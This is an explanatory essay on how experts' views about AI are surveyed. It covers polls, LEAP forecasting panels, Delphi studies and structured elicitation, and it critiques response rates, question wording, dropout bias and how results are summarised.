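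An AI researcher stopped people in the hall at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 and asked whether they had heard of AGI. Of the 38 who answered, 24 (63%) could say what the letters stand for. The margin of error is about 15 points, so the true share among people in the hall could have been anywhere from 48% to 78%. Some AI researchers had assumed that nearly everybody at the conference knew the term, and even a sample this small is enough to rule that out if it is roughly random.

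The poll could undercount people who know the term if those who think it is hype refuse to discuss it. The researcher left out two people who said yes and then walked away, but this makes little difference, because the share who know the term is 65% if both are counted as knowing it and 60% if neither is. A few others refused to answer. The researcher's impression was that the people who said no were confused rather than dismissive. The share would probably be higher now, since the term has spread widely in two years. Even so, the poll supports ESPAI's practice of defining its milestones instead of relying on a familiar name.

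The Clark Center at the University of Chicago puts one-sentence statements to a fixed panel of a few dozen senior economists at American universities. Each can agree, disagree, choose "uncertain" or give no opinion. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The centre publishes every answer under the economist's name and shows who did not answer, so a reader can see almost everything that a list of signatures leaves out.

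In 2017 the statement was that, "holding labor market institutions and job training fixed", the rising use of robots and AI would probably increase long-term unemployment substantially in rich countries. The panel was split, with no majority for or against. Most members agreed with a companion statement that the benefits would be large enough to compensate the workers who lost out. If the centre had collected signatures instead, it could have published a list of eminent economists who supported the unemployment statement, and readers would not have learned that as many others were unsure or disagreed.

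The wording is still loose. "Substantially" and "long periods" are undefined, so two economists who expect the same rise in unemployment could vote differently. The panel is also small and chosen by the centre, so its votes show what leading academic economists think, not what economists in general think. An answer of "agree" with a confidence of 8 doesn't specify when the effect would happen or how large it would be, so a policymaker who wants to know how many people will need retraining by 2030 would need a different instrument.

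### Mathematicians ask each other

In the autumn of 2026 mathematicians began to survey one another because AI was solving their open problems faster than most had expected. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. The three, who are early-career mathematicians at MIT, argue that famous mathematicians with secure jobs had dominated the debate.

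Their form was longer than the polls above, with 18 multiple-choice questions in the published results and several comment boxes. Respondents didn't seem to mind the length, since every question meant for all of them got at least 254 answers. The table combines those counts with the percentages from Romero's (2026) essay on the survey, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

| Question | Answers | Result |
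|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 266 | 70% down, 9% up |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 262 | 76% harder, 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 263 | 77% lower, 10% higher |
| Enjoying the use of AI in research | 230 | 55% no, 31% yes |

Romero presents the 55% in the last row as a share of all respondents, but the question began "If you use AI for your research", and 38 people skipped it. Those 38 may include people who dislike AI enough to avoid it, so the share who dislike AI could be higher than 55%.

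The result on careers has drawn the most attention. Respondents were asked whether "the probability of you continuing in academic math" had "increased or decreased over the last couple of months". A student who went from 90% to 89% and one who went from 90% to 10% would both answer "decreased", so a department can't use the 70% to estimate how many students it will lose. The 70% also combines people who no longer want the job with people who doubt they will get it. In the comments, one respondent hadn't changed any plans but thought AI would probably force them out of mathematics eventually. Another would rather leave than do mathematics mostly by using AI. These two would need different help from a university. Asking for the probability now and in July would have taken one more question and shown the size of the change.

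Nobody knows how many people saw the survey. Brandenberger and colleagues asked friends at other universities to send it to their departments, and it then spread through group chats and word of mouth. Students who are upset about AI are probably more likely to fill in such a form, which would push all four results in the same direction. But some people with a cheerful view of AI also answered at length. If 266 people split 70% to 9% on careers, about 186 saw their chances fall and 24 saw them rise. Even if the pessimists were four times as likely to reply as the optimists, they would still outnumber them by almost two to one, though they might no longer be a majority, because people who saw no change would make up a larger share. The survey, which Brandenberger and colleagues call "an informal temperature check", gives good reason to believe that discouragement is common among young mathematicians,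 mostly in the United States, but the 70% figure isn't reliable.

A survey like this is quick, which matters when opinion changes fast. The results came out three weeks after the form closed, while researchers were still waiting for ESPAI's full 2024 results. Even so, they were already out of date, because OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems two days before the form closed, and almost all the answers came in before that.

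Mark Hagen, a mathematician at the University of Bristol, wanted something closer to a structured conversation. His *Informal questionnaire for researchers* (Hagen, 2026) offers one form with 6 questions and another with 14, both with free-text answers, and he posts every reply word for word. Some questions are about the respondent's position in the profession and the economy, so that readers can see what the respondent has at stake. Respondents can withhold their names from publication, but they must give Hagen enough information to check that they do mathematical research.

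Letting people choose the length is a good way to get more replies, but it doesn't test the effect of length. People who pick the 14 questions probably have more to say, so longer answers on that form wouldn't show that asking more questions gets people to say more. To show that, Hagen would have to assign the forms at random. The short form may not feel short either, because both forms ask people to write in their own words, which discouraged many people from replying in the Cochrane trials.

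One reader replied that an anonymous multiple-choice survey would be more useful, because individual essays don't show what the wider community thinks, beyond "the few who are vocal". Hagen agreed that such a survey would be valuable, and understood that other people were planning one with the help of social scientists. Hagen's respondents can explain why AI is making them think of leaving, and might give reasons that no survey designer had thought to list. But counting those reasons wouldn't show how common they are among mathematicians.

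A new poll in November asked mathematicians about AI. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on a social network for mathematicians, participants must show that they have published an article in a mathematics journal in the last five years. They then get an anonymous link and rate statements about AI from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", skipping any they like. They can also write statements for others to rate. After answering, they see how everyone has voted so far, once at least five people have voted.

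The eligibility check keeps out outsiders, but as theHigherGeometer points out, it also excludes people who have finished a doctorate and are still waiting for a journal to accept their paper. Many of the 268 respondents to the earlier survey may fail it for the same reason, although their careers are the most exposed. People see the votes on a statement only after rating it, but those who learn that most colleagues disagree with them may rate the next statement on the same subject more cautiously. Because people can skip statements, a different group will vote on each one, probably those who feel strongly about it.

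## Panels that answer detailed questions again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its respondents to read long definitions, give probabilities, write out their reasons and return for another round. This is far more than the November poll asks of mathematicians, who can rate a few statements about AI and leave. To recruit respondents, the institute draws up lists of prominent people, pays those who join and tells them at the start how long it will need them, but few of the experts it invites accept.

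### Four months of argument

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts about threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 80 experts, 89 superforecasters and 172 questions. (A forum post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute has the two head counts the other way round.)

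Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams, first with experts and superforecasters kept apart and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their numbers. According to Hadshar, the institute wanted to reward persuasive written reasons as well as accurate predictions. That makes sense for questions about 2100, since nobody can pay a prize for accuracy within the participants' lifetimes. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the nearer questions, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well.

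The discussion hardly narrowed the groups' disagreement about AI. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups answered the same question, with the same end date, and had months to explain their views, so loose wording probably accounts for little of the gap. A short survey couldn't have shown this, because the two groups might have understood the question differently.

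In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, says he wanted to publish estimates of these risks so that others could say whether their own were higher or lower. People in policy debates often assume that the risks are large enough to matter without saying how large.

### Finding 339 experts

LEAP, which the institute started in June 2025, has no teams or debates. It asks for less work at a time, but every month for at least three years.

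Murphy and colleagues drew up a separate list for each of four kinds of expert. The computer scientists are the most-cited authors within each age group and authors of the top-rated papers at leading conferences. The economists include speakers and guests at conferences on AI and members of the Clark Center's panel. The company staff have worked on a leading model or work for a heavily funded AI firm. The policy researchers work at institutions prominent in the debate. The lists first held 1,773 names, but too few people joined, so the institute extended them to 4,013.

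| Group | Names on the extended list | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| AI companies | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| All | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The panel has 339 experts, so another 59 must have come from elsewhere. Most were probably among the 172 people whom invited experts recommended. If all 59 were, a recommended person was about five times as likely to join as someone on a list. The institute checked their credentials and turned away seven, but a panel that grows this way tends to over-represent friends of those who agreed to join. To limit this, Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to match the original 1,773 names.

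Superforecasters were much easier to recruit. The institute invited 67, and 60 took part. LEAP's comparisons of the two groups therefore include nearly all the invited superforecasters but only a small, self-selected share of the experts.

Experts can earn $2,000 a year, or about $227 an hour at the median of 44 minutes per survey. Superforecasters get half as much per survey and take 90 minutes, which comes to about $56 an hour. They also write longer explanations, with 47% running past 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. The higher pay may help recruit experts, but it doesn't seem to make them put in more effort once they join.

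At these rates, the second survey cost about $59,000 before prizes, and a year of 12 surveys would cost around $700,000. Grace and colleagues spent about $100,000 on respondents for the 2023 edition of ESPAI. For the larger sum, LEAP asks every expert the same 60 to 72 questions a year.

### From an idea to a scored answer

The institute collects ideas for questions from research papers, policy reports, forecasting platforms, company leaders' public claims and the panellists themselves. It rewrites each idea as a question that can be settled later, either from published data or by polling the panel. Panellists see the resolution criteria and past figures for whatever they are forecasting.

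Murphy and colleagues also want panellists to report what they really think, so they give accuracy prizes based on what statisticians call a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is the best-known example. Suppose a panellist believes an event has probability q but states p. The penalty is the squared gap between p and the outcome, so the penalty the panellist should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

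A panellist's expected penalty is smallest when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes 30% and says 50% raises their expected penalty by 0.04, the square of the difference. There are also prizes for the best written reasons. People and language models judge these together, and the institute keeps the criteria secret so that nobody can write to please the judges.

For quantities, panellists usually give three values, which they expect the outcome to fall below with 25%, 50% and 75% probability. The researchers can then split the total variance of the panel's forecasts into two parts, the average of each person's own variance and the variance between people's central forecasts. For the share of US work hours that will involve generative AI in 2030, the total standard deviation is 22 percentage points, and 53% of the variance comes from people's own uncertainty. Across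 all such questions, the two parts are about equal. With more experts, the researchers could estimate both parts more precisely, but neither part would get smaller.

The background figures shown to panellists can also turn out to be wrong. Panellists who forecast those work hours saw a starting value of 2%, taken from an economics paper. The economists later revised the paper, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% was nine times the original figure but is just over four times the new one. Nobody knows what the panel would have forecast if it had seen the revised figure.

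Some panellists also understood the same careful wording differently. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers a question about whether AI will solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. Forecasters who gave high probabilities tended to count any real speeding-up of human work, while those who gave low ones held to the rule that people probably couldn't have made the contribution without AI. Many of the low forecasters also pointed out that the prize committee must wait at least two years before paying out, which matters only if the question is about the award. Respondents to a question on drug sales similarly disagreed about what counts as an "AI-discovered" drug, and one asked whether decades-old statistical methods were AI.

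The institute found out about these readings only because it asks for written reasons. It can drop a question that went wrong or word the next one better. In a survey that collects only numbers, the different readings would have looked like differences of opinion about AI.

### Who keeps answering

The second survey, in August and September 2025, had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts fell by 23% and then 4%, but these figures seem to describe the whole panel. A 23% fall to 277 experts would mean that about 360 answered the first survey, but only 339 completed any of the first three. The loss among experts was therefore at most 18%.

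The second figure can also be checked against the losses that Murphy and colleagues list for each group between the second and third surveys, which range from 1.7% of economists to 7.2% of policy researchers. Applying these rates to the second survey's head counts leaves about 263 experts, a fall of 5%. The fall is 4% when the superforecasters and the public are included, which matches the published number.

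Participant counts for later surveys are harder to find. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the fourth survey, omits them, as do its posts on the ninth and tenth surveys, which ran from May to July 2026. The best evidence is the institute's report that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first survey and the eighth, which ran in April and May 2026. At most 399 could have answered the first, so at least 66% were still taking part about nine months later. That is good for a survey that takes this long. But if 7% of the listed experts joined and about two-thirds of them stayed, the later results come from roughly one in twenty of the people on the lists.

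Surveying the same people again shows who has changed their mind. The first and eighth surveys both asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants barely changed their rating, but 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. ESPAI draws mostly new respondents for each edition, so a shift of 0.2 there could simply be due to the change in respondents.

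Panellists who stay may become less typical, though, because they see the group's results after each survey and can compare their own forecasts with them. After a year, some of their agreement may come from seeing each other's forecasts.

### What the AGI date depends on

In LEAP's eighth survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but their median year was 2047.

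To count as AGI, a commercially available system must beat the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the human cost.

The condition makes the date earlier. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 in that case, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. By 2065 it is about 60%. The even-chance year without the condition would then be around 2057. (This is only approximate, since the two medians may come from different people.)

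The definition has a larger effect, and makes the date later. The exact size is unknown because nobody gave part of the panel an easier definition, but the same survey included a narrower milestone. Panellists estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster 2028. These dates are about 20 years earlier than the panel's dates for AGI. Some of that gap reflects a belief that software is easier for AI than law or management, but much of the rest probably comes from the word "every" in the AGI definition.

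An invented example shows how demanding that word is. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and each has a 99% chance of meeting the standard by 2045. If the chances were independent, the probability that all 100 meet it would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In reality they would rise and fall together, so the figure would be higher, but the date would still depend on the slowest occupation. The price limit and the vote add further delay, because a system might exist for years before it is cheap enough and most of the panel agrees about it.

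The panel expects significant developments before 2050, but a policymaker who reads "experts expect AGI in 2050" could easily conclude that little will happen before then. Murphy and colleagues contrast their results with company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Some of that disagreement is real, but a leader who means a system that can do most office work isn't contradicting an expert who names 2050 for a system that can do all of it. Forecasters have also tended to expect too little, as Todd (2026) found for the past 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

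The institute has been testing how wording affects answers within LEAP. It could give half of the panel the AGI question with "most occupations" instead of "every", and the difference between the two halves' dates would show how much that wording matters.

### Eight hours on the economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked participants for about eight hours of work on a single survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They recruited academic economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

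| Group | Contacted | Finished | Share | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, company staff and policy researchers | 4,866 | 147 | 3% | $100 an hour |
| Superforecasters | 54 | 38 | 70% | $60 an hour |
| General public | 1,395 | 401 | 29% | $30, later $40 |

Karger and colleagues then removed people who turned out not to fit their groups, leaving 69 economists, 27 company staff and 25 policy researchers.

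A response rate of 3% is about what the trials of questionnaire length would predict. Eight hours is 30 times as long as ESPAI, which got 15%. On the curve that Woolf and colleagues fitted to postal surveys, a form 30 times as long would get 2.3%. The same curve predicts 8.8% for a 44-minute survey, a little more than LEAP's 7%. The match must be partly luck, since those trials used much shorter forms and didn't survey AI experts. But people joined LEAP at about the rate expected for one survey, although they were signing up for some nine hours a year, so splitting up the work may make a large request seem smaller.

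The economists who answered were younger, less experienced and less cited than those on the list. Only 35% were in North America, compared with 55% of the list. Karger and colleagues had also invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. The paper describes the effect of weighting by experience and continent as minimal in one place. Elsewhere, it calls the effect on some forecasts of labour-force participation moderate to large, though well within the range of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues didn't weight company staff or policy researchers because there were so few of them.

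In return, the researchers got answers that a 15-minute survey can't provide. Respondents forecast economic growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, first overall and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and gave the probability of each scenario. If a respondent's probabilities didn't add up, or their overall forecast didn't fit their forecasts for the scenarios, the researchers wrote back and let them fix it, whereas ESPAI could only discard such answers.

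The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% around 2050 overall, and 3.5% if AI progress by 2030 is rapid. The share of adults who work or look for work would fall to 55% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 58.3% overall. The median AI expert expected higher growth in the rapid scenario, at 5.3%.

Because each person answered under several scenarios, Karger and colleagues could work out where the disagreement came from. Most of it was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon such AI will arrive. This suggests that better forecasts of AI capabilities wouldn't settle the policy argument about jobs. This finding rests on the 3% who finished, though, and economists who found the scenarios silly had little reason to spend a day on them.

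### When a forecast of votes became a probability

LEAP's first survey had also used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, but it asked what share of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030, not how likely each was. The average expert estimated 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. In the launch paper of November 2025, Murphy and colleagues described the 23% as the chance the average expert gave the rapid scenario.

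The two statements differ because an estimated vote share combines two things:

expected share = sum over possible futures of (probability of that future × share of the panel that would choose "rapid" in it)

Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Another is certain that 23% of the panel will choose it whatever happens. If the institute scores them by squared error, both should answer 23%, even though the first thinks "rapid" has a 23% chance of winning the vote and the second is sure it will lose. The answer equals the probability of the scenario only if the whole panel would agree on which scenario had come true, which is unlikely when panellists already disagree about what today's AI can do.

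Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed this out within days. One of the paper's authors at first defended the reporting, arguing that the panel's later judgement stands in for the truth and that this made it possible to offer prizes on the question. By early December the Forecasting Research Institute had changed the text of *Introducing LEAP*, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that progress matches the rapid scenario. The fullest explanation of the mistake, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, came out a few days later.

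The critics also objected to the slowest option. In that scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no better option. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless summarised the scenario as a plateau near current levels. The author who replied said that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. The institute had tried a version with a section on what AI can do now, but left it out to save each respondent a few minutes, so the panel had no shared starting point.

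Karger and colleagues asked economists for probabilities directly, and the average for the rapid scenario was 14%. Their survey began before the dispute, so the wording wasn't a response to it. The drop from 23% to 14% doesn't measure the effect of the wording, because the respondents were different too.

The panellists in the first survey answered an exact question, but the researchers introduced an error when they summarised the answers for readers. Shortening a question for a summary risks losing the precision of the long version. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), published by Good Judgment, the company through which LEAP recruits its superforecasters, makes a similar complaint. It objects that the institute's summary of the fifth survey made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI beating a forecasting benchmark and left out nuance that was in the full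 report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but anyone can compare the two texts.

Conditional forecasts are especially easy to misreport. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The institute writes in a heading that rapid progress "would increase" life expectancy. But Karger and colleagues warn in a footnote about such comparisons that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from the others in more than their AI. They might already be richer or more peaceful, and some of the ten-year gap would then come from those differences.

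Readers can also forget the exact event a question describes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because both models had already been released. A reader who remembers only "a 50% chance that a government restricts an AI model" would think the event had already happened.

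The Forecasting Research Institute itself compared estimates of two different events in September. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) set a 25% estimate of human extinction, which it attributed to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, against the institute's experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction is only the worst case of such a catastrophe, so the two sides disagree by even more than the gap between 25% and 2%.

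## Delphi studies, facilitated estimates and interviews

When LEAP's panellists misread a question, the Forecasting Research Institute finds out from their written reasons, after the survey has closed. In other formats, experts can discover a misreading while they can still change their answers. In a Delphi study they read one another's anonymous comments, in a facilitated workshop they talk with one another, and in an interview they can ask the researcher. These formats take more of each expert's time, so the groups are usually small.

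### A Delphi study, round by round

In 1963 Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described an experiment in which experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The experts answered a series of questionnaires instead of debating face to face. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* lists anonymity, rounds, feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers, such as the median, among the key features of the Delphi method.

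Traditionally, the first round consists of open questions, and the researchers turn the replies into a list of statements. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* found that most of the medical studies it reviewed skipped this step and started from the researchers' own list. This shortens the process by a round but gives panellists less say in what the questions are about. In the second round, panellists rate each statement. In the third, they see their own ratings next to the group's median and spread, often with anonymous comments, and may change their ratings. Researchers can repeat this step for as long as panellists are willing to continue.

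Delphi studies need a rule for when to stop. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025), which reports a Delphi study on software, gives three options: stop when panellists agree, when their answers no longer change much, or after a fixed number of rounds. The study used agreement, defined as an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the ratings) of at most 1 and a standard deviation of at most 1.5.

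Whether a panel has reached consensus can depend on the threshold used. Suppose ten panellists rate a statement from 1 to 5 and answer 1, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The middle half of the ratings runs from 3 to 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.1, so this would count as consensus under the software study's thresholds. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, in which specialists in the method agreed on how to report it, required at least 75% of panellists to choose one of the top two points on a seven-point scale. Only 60% chose the top two points here, so this would not count as consensus under a similar rule.

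Many researchers don't report enough about their Delphi studies for readers to judge them. *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology* reviewed 86 studies on ear, nose and throat medicine and rated the reliability of only nine as good. Most defined consensus, but many didn't explain how the researchers chose the panel or when they would stop the study.

### Rating 24 risks in three rounds

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, from fraud to weapons. The panel had 272 people who work on such risks, and 214 of them (79%) finished all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Most of the other panellists probably came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form, so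 a response rate for the whole panel cannot be calculated.

Panellists rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. After each round they saw the written comments and charts of everyone's ratings. One panellist raised their rating of governments' responsibility "after further reflection", arguing that market incentives alone had not been enough to fix biased systems.

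Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were on the median itself. (Their supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) The ten ratings in the example above would fail, because only four are on the median. Of the groups that panellists rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, 81% met the rule, compared with 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable". That contrast is striking, because three of the five possible answers are within one point of a median in the middle of the scale, but only two are within one point of a median at the end.

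The most prominent figures in the paper's summary didn't depend on consensus. For each risk, panellists spread 100 points over five levels of harm, and the team averaged the results. On average, panellists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody takes new measures. The average for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. With "pragmatic" measures, five risks stayed above 10%.

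These percentages are easy to misread because "catastrophic" covered ten kinds of harm. More than a million deaths qualified, but so did a loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. A panellist who gave 20% may have been thinking of an expensive series of cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and that panellists may have pictured different policies when they read "pragmatic". They also note that forecasting tournaments produced much lower estimates for 2030, putting the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people between 0.01% and 0.35%.

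The comments exposed some misreadings. One panellist asked whether to count all the harm from an AI system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Panellists struggled with the question about the risk of mistreating AI systems because none of the ten kinds of harm covered harm to an AI, and the team left that risk out of its charts. A Delphi study can therefore reveal that a question doesn't work, but researchers who rewrite the question partway through can no longer compare its answers across rounds.

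Panellists rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so just 34 people rated environmental harm. As in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, specialists may have rated their own subject too highly.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi, a version of the method that aims to map disagreement instead of reducing it. In 2024 the team invited 203 researchers, officials and others to answer questions about European AI regulation. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. The team counted agreement as high if more than 80% of answers fell on two neighbouring points, such as 1 and 2 on a five-point scale. Panellists broadly agreed that the durability of AI regulation depends more on enforcement than on technical details. They also thought some of the policies they liked best,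 such as more citizen participation, were unlikely to happen.

In their second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked mostly new questions, referred only to general findings from the first round, and let newcomers join. This brought in more views, but panellists could not revise their earlier answers, so the result is closer to two short surveys than to an ordinary Delphi study.

### The IDEA protocol and models of misuse

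The steps of the IDEA protocol are investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the material and make a private estimate, discuss their reasons with a facilitator present, and then make a second private estimate. The researchers combine the second estimates mathematically. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that the discussion is meant to let experts clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree.

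For each quantity, experts usually give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. This reduces overconfidence, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Since experts choose their own confidence level, researchers often stretch or shrink the ranges to a common one:

new low = best − (best − low) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

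The upper bound is calculated the same way. If an expert's best guess is 30%, with a range of 20% to 50% at 60% confidence, the range at 80% confidence is about 17% to 57%.

Murray and colleagues tried a simpler form of the protocol in a two-hour online workshop. They asked how likely a cybercrime group would be to create working malware with the help of an AI model, given the hardest task that the model could solve in a test of hacking skills. Without AI, the chance was 25%. Experts had 15 minutes for each of five tasks, including five minutes of discussion. Murray and colleagues invited twenty people, of whom eleven accepted and seven finished. They then excluded two of the seven for misreading the question, a mistake they discovered only by talking to the two experts.

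The experts also asked how well the target would be defended, how long the criminals would have, and whether the model could solve the task every time or had done so once. These gaps remained even though Murray and colleagues had spent some effort on the scenario. The estimates rose to between 30% and 35% for the AI models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks in the test.

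In a larger project, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put such estimates into a model of the yearly damage from an attack:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The model multiplies the estimates, so disagreements grow. If one expert's figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success are each twice a colleague's, the total is eight times as high.

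The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in two rounds with a discussion led by superforecasters. They covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Even this one scenario required each expert to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, or 50 sets of estimates. One expert may have overlooked the starting value without AI, because they gave a figure three times lower, which would mean that AI hinders criminals. Another gave the same answer at all five levels for one factor.

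For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The spread of the human answers is more useful, since it shows that the experts disagree much more about the number of attackers and the damage they would do than about whether an attack would succeed.

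### Weighting experts by test questions

Murray and colleagues gave all nine experts equal weight. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke published a method, usually called the classical model, that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on simulating expert panels with language models, places it in the same tradition as Delphi.

The researcher already knows the answers to the test questions, and the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the scale into four bands. Over many questions, a calibrated expert's bands should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Cooke's formulas are

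C = probability that χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

weight = C × K if C reaches a chosen cutoff, and 0 otherwise

N is the number of test questions, pᵢ is the share of true answers that should fall in band i, and sᵢ is the share that did. The variable χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which approximates how far a perfectly calibrated expert's shares would differ from the expected ones by chance. C is therefore roughly the probability that such an expert would do at least this badly. K measures how informative the expert is and is higher for narrower ranges.

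Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten test questions. Ana's four bands contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true answers. The sum in the formula is 0.075, which gives 1.5 when multiplied by 20, and C is 0.68. Ben's bands contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten answers fall outside his 90% ranges. His sum is 0.75 and his C is 0.002. Even if Ben's ranges are narrow enough to give him a K of 2, compared with 1 for Ana, he gets about half a percent of the total weight. If Ana expects 100 attacks a year and Ben expects 400, the plain average is 250 and the weighted average is 102. A cutoff of 0.05 would exclude Ben, and the answer would be 100.

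Test questions similar enough to the real one are hard to find. Researchers could test cybersecurity experts on figures from past ransomware attacks, but someone who knows those figures well may still be a poor judge of how AI will change these attacks. There are hardly any past cases of losing control over advanced AI to ask about.

### Agreement without persuasion

Critics of Delphi object that a panel can move towards agreement without anybody changing their mind for a good reason. This can happen when dissenters leave. Suppose 70 of 100 panellists support a statement, and then a tenth of the supporters and half of the opponents drop out. The remaining panel has 63 supporters and 15 opponents, so support has risen from 70% to 81%, enough to pass a 75% threshold.

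*Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for medical researchers, gives examples of dropout ranging from 0% in a panel of fewer than ten to 17% in a much larger one. Saeri and colleagues lost 21% of their panel. If everyone who left such a panel disagreed with the majority, 90% agreement among the remaining 79% would mean only 71% agreement among those who started.

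Researchers can check for this by comparing the early answers of people who left with those of people who stayed. *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data*, a plan for a medical Delphi study, includes this check and invites everyone to the second round, even if they didn't answer the first.

Panellists may also move towards the group's view simply to conform. Anonymity helps, but *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* notes that people may still defer to authority if they can see which institutions the others belong to. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* cites earlier research in which people with more expertise changed their opinions less between rounds.

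In the malware workshop, the experts talked to each other, so they were not anonymous. The table shows their estimates for the easiest task, when the chance without AI was 25%.

| Expert | Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30% | 28% |
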